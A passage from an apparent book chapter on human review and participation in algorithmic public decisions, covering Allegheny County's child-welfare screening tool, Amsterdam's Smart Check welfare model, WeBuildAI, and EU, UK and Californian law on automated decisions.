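In the version where the model is wrongly confident about the small group, it refers the same share of both groups to caseworkers, so the arrangement looks even-handed. But caseworkers see most of the errors about the majority and fewer than half of those about the small group. Overall accuracy on the automatically decided files rises to 97.9 per cent, but the small group's error rate on those files is 13 times the majority's, up from 5 times before referral. This can happen when people in the small group share a feature that usually has a different explanation.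 If three addresses in two years nearly always went with an error in the old files, the model will be confident that there is an error in the file of a woman who has moved between relatives who care for her.

Where the model's low confidence is justified, a caseworker sees 45 of the 50 errors. The burden falls on the 75 people whose files the model classified correctly. They wait for a decision, and perhaps send more documents or receive a home visit, almost six times as often as people in the majority. A correct decision that comes three weeks late may be of little use to a family that needs a nursery place by Monday.

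Lowering the cut-off would reduce the delay but let more errors through. Raising it would catch few confident errors, because those are the last files to fall below it. The office would do better to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to each group and having enough of their files with known answers. Confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy for a whole class of cases while working elsewhere, as GPT-5-mini's was on the deception questions.

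Referral also assumes that the caseworker judges the files she receives more accurately than the model does. The deferral rule described earlier accounts for this only if the office knows how often caseworkers misjudge the small group. If caseworkers share the mistaken assumptions about normal households that are built into the model, referral delays the group's decisions without correcting them.

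### Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline

The most closely studied case of people reviewing an unequal score comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, hotline staff there have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool uses county records, including a family's past contact with child protection, the courts and the jail, to produce a score from 1 to 20. Race is not an input. The county investigates reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor decides against it.

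Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions from 2016 to 2018 with the results of relying on the tool alone and investigating every family it scored 15 or higher. Relying on the tool would have led to investigations of 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff investigated 61.8 and 52.8 per cent respectively, a gap of 9 points.

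The county then sent the team an updated dataset with better records of which cases were already active. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reran the analysis on this data and reports a gap of 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone (67.9 against 50.0 per cent) and 7.1 for the staff (50.2 against 43.1). It also shows how a cut-off can bring one group more scrutiny, as the default to investigate applied to 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children.

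These figures compare the staff with the tool, so they don't show whether the staff treated Black and white families more equally than before the tool arrived. Two other studies provide evidence on this. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) used about 23,600 reports from 2015 to 2017, and *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used 79,725 from 2010 to 2019. The table gives the racial gap in investigation rates in percentage points.

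| Study | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| Stapleton and colleagues (updated data) | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | – |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two count children, the others count reports, and the periods differ. All three estimates for the tool alone are well above those for the staff using it, but the size of that difference is less certain. In the updated data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating about 59 per cent of the Black and white children, while the staff investigated about 47 per cent, and investigating more families can by itself widen the gap. Fogliato and colleagues held the overall rate equal and found a difference of 6 points instead of nearly 11.

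### The dispute over what the Allegheny numbers show

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide without people. For a family in Pittsburgh, the relevant question is whether the tool made things better or worse than they were when staff worked without it. The comparison with the tool alone still shows what the staff contributed, and it matters to an agency that might one day cut staff to save money, as critics of the tool fear.

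The studies disagree on the question about unaided staff. Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the racial gap, as the investigation rate fell from 68 to 62 per cent for reports involving Black children and from 59 to 53 per cent for the rest. Logan Stapleton, who worked on both the original analysis and the rerun, told the Associated Press for a 2022 investigation, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families."

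Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31 per cent, although the effect faded somewhat in later years. It narrowed most, by 6 points, at the highest scores, where investigation is the default. Limiting discretion seems to have helped here. Before the tool, staff had investigated high-scoring Black families more readily than high-scoring white families, and the default pushed them towards treating both alike. Differences between individual screeners also shrank.

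A racial gap can narrow because an agency investigates fewer Black families or because it investigates more white ones. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, which campaigns against such tools, complained on its blog that an earlier official finding of smaller disparities partly reflected more cases opened on white children (NCCPR, 2019). The newer results partly fit this objection. Investigations at the highest scores became more common after 2016, with a larger increase for white families.

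Rittenhouse and colleagues answer that decisions improved for both groups. Among all reports about white children, the share that staff set aside but that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per cent. Among reports about Black children, it fell from 3.02 to 2.70 per cent. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell by 18 per cent for each group. This is a fair reply to the charge that the county merely spread the harm more evenly. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues judge the decisions against later ones made by the same agency, and the rate of missed cases remained more than twice as high for Black children. Two of the three authors also helped to develop the tool.

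Nobody has settled whether the staff's decisions were more accurate than the tool's. In the original analysis, the tool was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the staff for 46.5 per cent. In the updated data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the staff, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. Their measure counts an investigation as right if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the family again within two months. An investigation can change both outcomes, for example by getting a family help that prevents a removal. Staff also told the researchers that they were trying to judge present danger, which neither outcome measures well.

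### How the staff departed from the score

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. Many thought the tool overestimated risk for families with long official records and underestimated it for those without them. The county's data includes a family's use of public services but not its visits to a private therapist. Black families in the county have more recorded contact with public services on average, so correcting for it would narrow the racial gap even if nobody had race in mind. One supervisor described the smaller gap as an unintended outcome.

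In one case, the family got the maximum score of 20 because it had many earlier reports and had used public mental-health services more than 50 times. The caseworker wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody and a home investigation would have achieved nothing. In another, the score was low, but the caller alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed medicine, and an earlier report contained a similar allegation. The caseworker decided to recommend an investigation. Staff said the tool gave little or no weight to the current caller's allegations.

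Five caseworkers said they also allowed for biased reporting, such as calls about Black parents for conduct that callers would overlook in white parents. The interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed participants the disparity figures before asking about fairness, so some of the caseworkers' account may be hindsight. The statistics support part of it. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, and that the smaller gap came from their use of other information.

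For more than a year, a software fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score, usually because a database query had returned zeros in place of a family's records. When the displayed score was too low, staff investigated more often than they did for families with similar true scores that were displayed correctly. The families they investigated in these cases were also more likely to receive services, which suggests that staff, who had heard the call and could still look up the correct records, had recognised real risk.

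Staff did less well when the fault wrongly triggered the default to investigate. They investigated a larger share of these families than of comparable ones, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, so this is only a hint that staff accept the default when disagreeing with it requires a supervisor's approval. The fault also did not occur at random, which weakens both comparisons.

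### Colorado, where the score corrected the staff

In Allegheny County, people's decisions produced a narrower gap than the score alone would have. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes something close to the reverse in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. A randomised trial covering 4,681 children gave the teams a risk score for some families and withheld it for others. As in Allegheny County, the score summarised past records and did not include the current allegation. Staff did not have to consult it, and no score made an investigation the default.

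Among children with below-average risk, teams working without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the score, they investigated both groups at similar rates. A low score may have prompted them to question an impression they would otherwise have acted on. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups used to calculate this result, and siblings shared a single decision. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, and the trial was too small to rule out harm to the Black children whom teams no longer investigated.

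The evidence is stronger for children as a whole. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations when teams had the score, a small but statistically significant improvement. Hospital records are also a better measure than foster care, because the agency does not produce them. Teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have used the score as a summary of the past, which let them focus more on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse and would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. They had to simulate that comparison because the law did not allow the county to let the score decide.

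### Reviewers who pass the bias on or add to it

American courts have had worse results with a similar arrangement. Judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial see a risk score and may depart from it. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Albright, in which the racial gap in detention grew after courts introduced the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. According to Cheng and colleagues, the decisions judges made with the scores were more unequal than both their earlier decisions and the algorithm's recommendations. Fogliato and colleagues also cite a study in which uneven use of such scores widened the gap between rich and poor.

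People may also follow errors towards leniency but resist errors towards harshness, or the reverse. In Maryland, officials' mistakes sometimes led to the wrong recommended sentence. Judges became more lenient when the mistake favoured a violent offender, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh. The Greek teachers described earlier tended to do the opposite, leaving more of a harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. So an office cannot assume that reviewers will at least catch the mistakes that hurt people.

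People can readily follow advice that experimenters have deliberately slanted. The analysts who worked with Claude Code mostly adopted whichever option their agent had been told to favour. In the study of psychiatric patients, prompts to think harder did not remove the bias. If the agent's options had favoured one group of farmers over another, the analysts' reports would probably have done the same.

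### What the good cases had in common

The reviewers differed most clearly in what they knew. Hotline staff in both counties had an allegation that was not included in the score, while the analysts had the same data as their agent. Someone with no independent information can reject a biased recommendation only on suspicion. The extra information also has to be relevant to the model's particular error. A recruiter who saw a job applicant's photograph would have information the model lacked, but her decisions would probably be less fair.

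Reviewers need time to use what they know. Allegheny staff could search the underlying records, and supervisors could send someone to visit before deciding. Many of these workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and Fogliato and colleagues wonder whether later recruits would do as well. Ruth has the employer's letter, but with ten minutes for the whole file, she may not get to it.

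Reviewers also need the authority to override the algorithm, and a rule that permits overrides does not guarantee it. In the original Allegheny data, supervisors decided against investigation for 21 per cent of the children for whom it was the default. Polish employment advisers had a similar power on paper, but some of their managers forbade them to use it. More freedom to override does not always make treatment more equal, however. The default in Allegheny County appears to have narrowed the racial gap by making it harder for supervisors to decide against investigating white families with high scores.

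That result, like the one from the courts, depends on the reviewers' own biases. Discretion helps when their judgement is fairer than the score, but when it is less fair, discretion spreads their bias to cases the score had right. It is impossible to tell which is happening from a single override. Ruth dismissed the flag on the house painter out of kindness to a man she had known for years, but she had never met Marta. If the applicants whom caseworkers know and like come mostly from one part of town, everyone else will face the model's errors without that help. The office could detect this by counting how often caseworkers lift and add flags for each group of applicants, then checking a sample of both against the facts.

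## Giving affected people a say in the design

Human review begins only after the designers have decided what the model predicts and which data it uses. Participation gives affected people, such as Marta, a say in those earlier decisions.

### What there is to decide

| Decision | The question for a benefits office | What someone like Marta might say |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Should the office score applicants at all? | Spend the money on helping people with the form |
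| What to predict | Fraud, or any serious error? | A forgotten payslip is not a lie |
| Which data to use | Are payroll records and old addresses fair evidence? | One of my employers reports late |
| How to trade errors | How many needless checks is one caught error worth? | A three-week check can cost a child a place |
| Who reviews | Who looks at a flagged file, and for how long? | Somebody who will read my employer's letter |
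| How to appeal | Do payments continue in the meantime? | I can't wait nine weeks |

Some of these questions are factual. An office could find out whether payroll records lag by interviewing a few parents. How many needless checks to accept is a question of values, and the people who will undergo the checks have a claim to be heard on it even if they know nothing that the designers don't already know.

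The earlier choices also limit the later ones. Once an office has decided to look for errors, a meeting about data can only affect how well it does so. The Pulitzer Center reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

### From being told to holding a veto

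An office *informs* people when it tells them what it will do. It *consults* them when it asks for their views but doesn't have to follow them. In a *joint decision*, the office can't proceed on its own, because affected people hold some of the votes or must agree to the plan. A *veto* lets them stop the plan even if everyone else supports it. A group may have different powers over different questions. For example, it may be able to veto the use of medical records but only be consulted on the cut-off.

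A veto only lets people reject a system. Parents who could block a model but had no part in designing it might have to choose between a bad system and none.

When designers give affected people a say, they usually do it by consulting them. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) analysed 80 research papers that called their approach participatory and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects asked people about particular details of a system but did not let them make the key design decisions.

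### WeBuildAI: models that vote for people

412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, went further. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations that feed people. Dispatchers choose who gets each donation, and one may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose what was convenient, so 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so reaching a poorer neighbourhood can mean a longer drive. There is no right answer to how far volunteers should drive to do so.

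In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe a method for letting the people involved settle that question. Over a year, they worked with three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant built a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on every donation.

The researchers began with interviews about what makes an allocation fair, and chose eight factors from the answers. These included travel time, the poverty rate around the recipient, and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get the food. From these answers, a program learned how much weight the participant gave each factor:

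*score* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈

Each *x* is the recipient's value for one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the participant's weight for that factor. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time, +3 for poverty, and zero for everything else. A nearby recipient with values of 0.25 and 0.2 scores 0.1, while a more distant one in a poorer area, with values of 0.5 and 0.6, scores 0.8 and ranks higher. The program allows for some randomness in people's answers, so an occasional inconsistent choice does little harm.

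Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. Each then compared their rule with the learned model, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule. One shelter director kept his rule even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his choices, against 90 per cent for the learned model, because he thought policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

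For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule converts the rankings into points. With three recipients, first place gets 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. The rankings below are invented.

| Voter | Shelter | Pantry | After-school club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Volunteer | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pantry director | 1 | 2 | 0 |
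| Total with equal votes | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total with weighted votes | 33 | 24 | 6 |

With equal votes the pantry wins, since nobody ranks it last. However, all but one participant wanted votes to depend on people's roles. On average they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. They gave the staff the largest share mainly because the staff knew the whole operation. When each group's share is divided among its members, each staff member gets about 15 votes and each volunteer or recipient gets about 3. With those weights the shelter wins, as the staff member wanted.

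Finally, the software shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with the reasons and each group's average ranking. The dispatcher makes the decision, so the software is still decision support.

### What the votes changed

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all.

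| | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas without making drives longer. Choosing recipients at random would have spread it more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32, but would not have favoured the poorer areas.

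These results come from a simulation. It excluded organisations that were closed or did not take that type of food, but it did not test whether the chosen organisation would have accepted the donation or whether a volunteer would have come forward, both of which the dispatchers had to deal with. It also compared an algorithm designed with participation to people working without an algorithm, so it does not show how much of the difference came from participation. An algorithm using sensible weights that the staff wrote down in an afternoon might have done just as well.

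Participation corrected the staff's mistaken belief that volunteers cared mostly about short drives. Some volunteers' models gave as much weight to recipients' needs. One staff member concluded that she had probably been hearing only from volunteers who complained.

Most of the other benefits reported in *WeBuildAI* concern attitudes. Participants called the algorithm fair, trusted it more and sympathised with the charity's difficulties. But one volunteer trusted the charity less when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

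The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One staff member gave priority to poorer areas when she wrote a rule, but to travel time when she compared pairs of options, a task that reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model based on her comparisons. If the researchers had only asked her to write a rule, they would have recorded a different policy as her view.

The method gave a vote to people who run, supply and carry out the service, but not to those with the most at stake, the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food seldom know how it reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. All but one of the participants were white.

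### Substitutes for the people affected

Finding participants takes time, and some designers use stand-ins. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes "proxy-based participation", in which other people or even algorithms represent those whom a system will affect, and warns of significant drawbacks. For example, Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025) used 70 AI-generated characters with various AI-related jobs to test the 253 questions in *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity*. A team can ask these questions about its AI system, and they cover the people involved, the data, the process, the system and its governance. Such a test may reveal a confusing question, but an imaginary applicant can't report a problem that no one has written about, such as a late payroll record.

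The WeBuildAI team has continued to work with real participants. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* describes the team's work with an international food-rescue organisation to extend the method to more places while still reflecting local interests. The team will have to find out whether people can build models they recognise as their own without spending several hours with a researcher.

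### Smart Check: what Amsterdam built

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model that would screen welfare applications in place of caseworkers. It was supposed to flag fewer applications for investigation and find errors in a larger share of those it flagged. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

Smart Check used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how much each variable adds to a score.

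Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by an investigative newsroom, points to two weaknesses in these files. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

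An application that scored above 0.56 went on for further checks. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the official public description of Smart Check, says that one employee would check whether the file was worth investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. It also mentions training against automation bias.

### What the Participation Council won and lost

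The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal-data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved Smart Check. In the autumn of 2021, officials also presented it to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare, but the council did not approve it.

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, where the city publishes research, Council members thought it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk. They also objected to processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities, and to the lack of democratic control. The designers removed age and used fewer variables, but in March 2022 the Council still advised the city to stop, arguing that Smart Check was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

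The Council's members had asked for higher benefits, less paperwork and less distrust. The city could answer that caseworkers already read every application, so the choice was between two ways of screening, not between screening and privacy. It could add that Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud. But the city would then be assuming that it should go on screening everyone for suspicion, which the members had not asked for.

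The Council thus had some influence over which data to use but none over whether to build the system. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that its members would never have agreed, because they feared another scandal. After the childcare benefits affair, that fear was reasonable. Members of the elected city council had even less influence. They learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed".

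### One model, several kinds of fairness

In May 2022 the city tested the first version for bias. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. How unfair such a model looks, and to whom, depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
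|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The measures conflict because the groups differed in the share of files that investigators would judge worth investigating. About 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate (13.7 divided by 0.259), compared with about 40 per cent of the others. When groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

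The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. That choice is defensible, and because it rested on values, benefit recipients could have had a say in it. But the Council had stopped taking part by the time of the bias test.

The city also took the unusual step of measuring its caseworkers' bias. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the opposite of the model's pattern.

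### Reweighting and the live pilot

The designers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training files. Suppose the files include 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. A designer could count each Western file worth investigating as 1.25 files and each such non-Western file as 0.83, then swap the weights for the remaining files. Half of each group then counts as worth investigating, so the model no longer learns to treat anything associated with nationality as a sign of error.

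Amsterdam reweighted its files in the same direction, and the nationality gap in wrong flags almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the reweighting widened the gap for full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. De Zwart warned the city that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, and that discrimination against such subgroups would be hard to detect.

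In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the other direction.

| Who screened | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men, with little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

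In the pilot, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Nobody has established why the pattern reversed. Some of the reversal could be due to chance, since only a fraction of the 1,600 cases were wrongly flagged.

Accounts of the model's accuracy also conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and barely changed the chance that one would find something. Lighthouse relied on totals the city calculated for it, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which matters for any comparison between them and the model.

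The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the files it learned from were worth investigating, so it overestimated how common errors were among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off to reduce the number of flags, but there was no similarly simple way to fix the reversed bias.

### Stopping, and going back to the caseworkers

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. De Koning had wanted about twelve more months to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

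There is a case for stopping even without proof of discrimination. Welfare applicants can't go elsewhere, so the city needed good reason to believe the model helped before exposing them to its errors. But the model's gain in accuracy was disputed, and its bias had changed direction between the test and the pilot. In a recommendation that month, De Zwart likewise argued that the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk.

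Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it was "a bit like no decision". The city returned to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime Council member, accepted that the existing process discriminated and added that the Council had always said so.

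The objection shows that the city still had work to do on human bias, but not that the model was the right remedy, because replacing one bias with a similar one gains nothing. The city promised a report on human bias but repeatedly postponed it. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council, says that a second person checks every decision and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The second person will catch slips but may well share the first person's assumptions.

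The problem extends beyond Amsterdam. In 2025, the Dutch labour inspectorate (Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie) interviewed 18 benefits caseworkers in nine municipalities and discussed fictional cases with them. The caseworkers differed in how far they took an applicant's circumstances into account, even within one municipality, and the inspectorate warned that this could lead to unequal treatment. Some variation is intended, since the law requires caseworkers to fit the benefit to the person. Only comparing similar cases, as Amsterdam did while building Smart Check, can show which differences are unfair.

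### When participation lends approval

*An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) describes projects that borrow participatory techniques to win acceptance for systems that designers have already largely completed. For instance, users may comment on a screen while the model behind it stays the same. Public agencies have also used these techniques to make communities more comfortable with a system during its roll-out.

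Smart Check supports part of this criticism. The Council's members advised the city to abandon the project, but the city proceeded. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents the project as an example of citizen participation and says that the Council gave "valuable input", in a sentence that doesn't mention the advice to abandon it.

The city abolished the Council in January 2024, saying that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The published explanation does not mention Smart Check, and nothing shows that the abolition was connected to it. Under amended rules, clients or their representatives are meant to hold at least six of up to twelve seats on a successor (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The new body is also advisory, so even a majority of clients on it would not have a veto.

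Defenders of consultation can reasonably reply that the Council did get age removed, and that its objections came up again in the political debate that ended the project. A veto would have let 15 unelected people overrule a city government that also answers to taxpayers and to residents who might have gained from fairer screening. Affected people may also disagree among themselves, as the volunteers and staff did over how much poverty should count.

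That reply justifies keeping the final decision with elected politicians, but not waiting until officials have settled the main question before asking people for advice. A city could consult before it commits any money, publish the advice in full and explain in writing why it rejects any of it. It could also agree beforehand on which results would end a pilot.

Delgado and colleagues describe a case of deeper participation. From 2006 to 2011, American lawyers and computer scientists worked together on software that finds relevant documents for a lawsuit. The lawyers largely determined what the software had to achieve and how to evaluate it. The organisers ran the work as a long role-play of a lawsuit, which let the lawyers and computer scientists learn how each other worked, and they refused to simplify the task to suit the software. But these lawyers were experts who would use the tool,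 and their profession could have declined to adopt it, whereas Marta has no comparable power over the benefits office.

### Better decisions or only more acceptance

Few projects measure whether participation improves decisions. WeBuildAI has the best figures, but they can't separate the effect of participation from that of using an algorithm. The lawyers' project helped an influential group of judges and litigators to accept the software, but this doesn't show that their decisions improved. Field workers also helped to design an algorithm that estimates what supplies refugee camps need. The Living Library's *Co-designing algorithms for governance* reports that their knowledge changed the choice of data and helped to avoid reinforcing biases. It also reports that it is unclear whether the camps received better service.

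In the case of Smart Check, too, nobody can say whether the Council's change reduced wrong flags, because the city never compared versions of the model with and without age. The Council's larger warning, that the model might discriminate, proved well founded. If the city had followed it in March 2022, it would have avoided the pilot and some of the expense, but it would also have missed its chance to test the model. It's also impossible to judge from one correct warning how often such councils are right.

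An office could run a better test by having one team build a model from the files alone and another build one after working with applicants. It could then run both models on old cases that independent reviewers had re-examined. If the second model made fewer mistakes about people with late payroll records or unusual households, participation would have improved decisions, whether or not anyone liked the process more. This test would work for questions of fact, but it could not determine how many needless checks are worth one caught error. On that question, the case for giving applicants a say rests on their right to influence a burden they will bear.

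## What law and standards require

The law rarely gives people like Marta a say in whether an agency scores them. More often, it requires a human to take part in the decision, and the rules differ on what that human has to do.

Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing Daniel, a packer, because he packs 30 per cent fewer boxes than his colleagues. His manager, Petra, looks at the recommendation for 30 seconds and clicks "confirm". A doctor's note in Daniel's personnel file put him on lighter duties after a back injury, but the software does not use the file and Petra does not open it.

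### Article 22 and token reviews

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A dismissal has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Daniel's case therefore depends on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to make Article 22 inapplicable, Petra's click would exclude his dismissal.

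The EU's data-protection authorities rejected that reading in their 2018 guidelines. A reviewer's involvement must be more than token. She needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time. Thirty seconds is not enough to read Daniel's file, though it might be enough to notice that the software has confused two workers with the same name. Petra probably fails the test, however senior she is, because she ignored relevant data.

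The employer would then need one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with Daniel, a law authorises it, or he has explicitly consented. None fits well. An employer with a manager available to decide would struggle to show that an automated decision was necessary, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer's request for consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, Daniel could demand human intervention, give his side and contest the decision.

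These protections apply only when the decision is automated. If somebody really took part in it, Article 22 does not apply, even if the decision was bad. Had Petra spent an hour on the file and still got it wrong, Daniel would have to rely on employment law and his other data-protection rights.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for someone whom a bank then refused a loan. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that the bank had made the decision. Without the ruling, the agency could have avoided Article 22 and kept its explanation to itself, while the bank would have had to explain a score it did not understand.

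If managers at the warehouse confirm nearly every recommendation, Daniel could argue that the software had in effect dismissed him before Petra looked. His argument would be stronger if an outside firm produced the recommendations, because the SCHUFA case also involved two organisations. The court did not set a percentage for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

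The SCHUFA test measures how much a score influences decisions, not how often the score is wrong. A court might find that Spanish police drew strongly on VioGén's ratings whether those ratings were excellent or poor. Reviewers who often depart from a score could satisfy the court even if their changes make decisions worse, as happened when doctors reading knee scans rejected correct advice.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation when the EU's amendments to its AI law took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

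### The British version

In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the United Kingdom's version of the GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated analysis of personal characteristics such as performance at work. Daniel's packing score is profiling, and Petra added nothing to it, so her involvement probably wouldn't count as meaningful under this test either.

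The EU forbids solely automated decisions unless an exception applies, while British law generally allows them with safeguards. Under Article 22C, the employer must tell Daniel about the decision and let him respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22B keeps stricter limits for sensitive data. If the software had used Daniel's sickness record, which is health data, the employer could not have let it make the decision without his explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest.

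Article 22D lets the government define meaningful involvement by regulation. The regulations could give employers a clearer rule, such as a duty to read the personnel file, or they could lower the standard. The British approach also relies more on review after the decision. As Marta found, such a review can come too late. Daniel could lose several weeks' wages before somebody reads the doctor's note.

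### California's rule for employers

California's SB 947, signed in September 2026, is aimed at employers who let software discipline or dismiss workers. It follows SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relied primarily on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to examine its output and compile other relevant information, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations, work samples or witness interviews.

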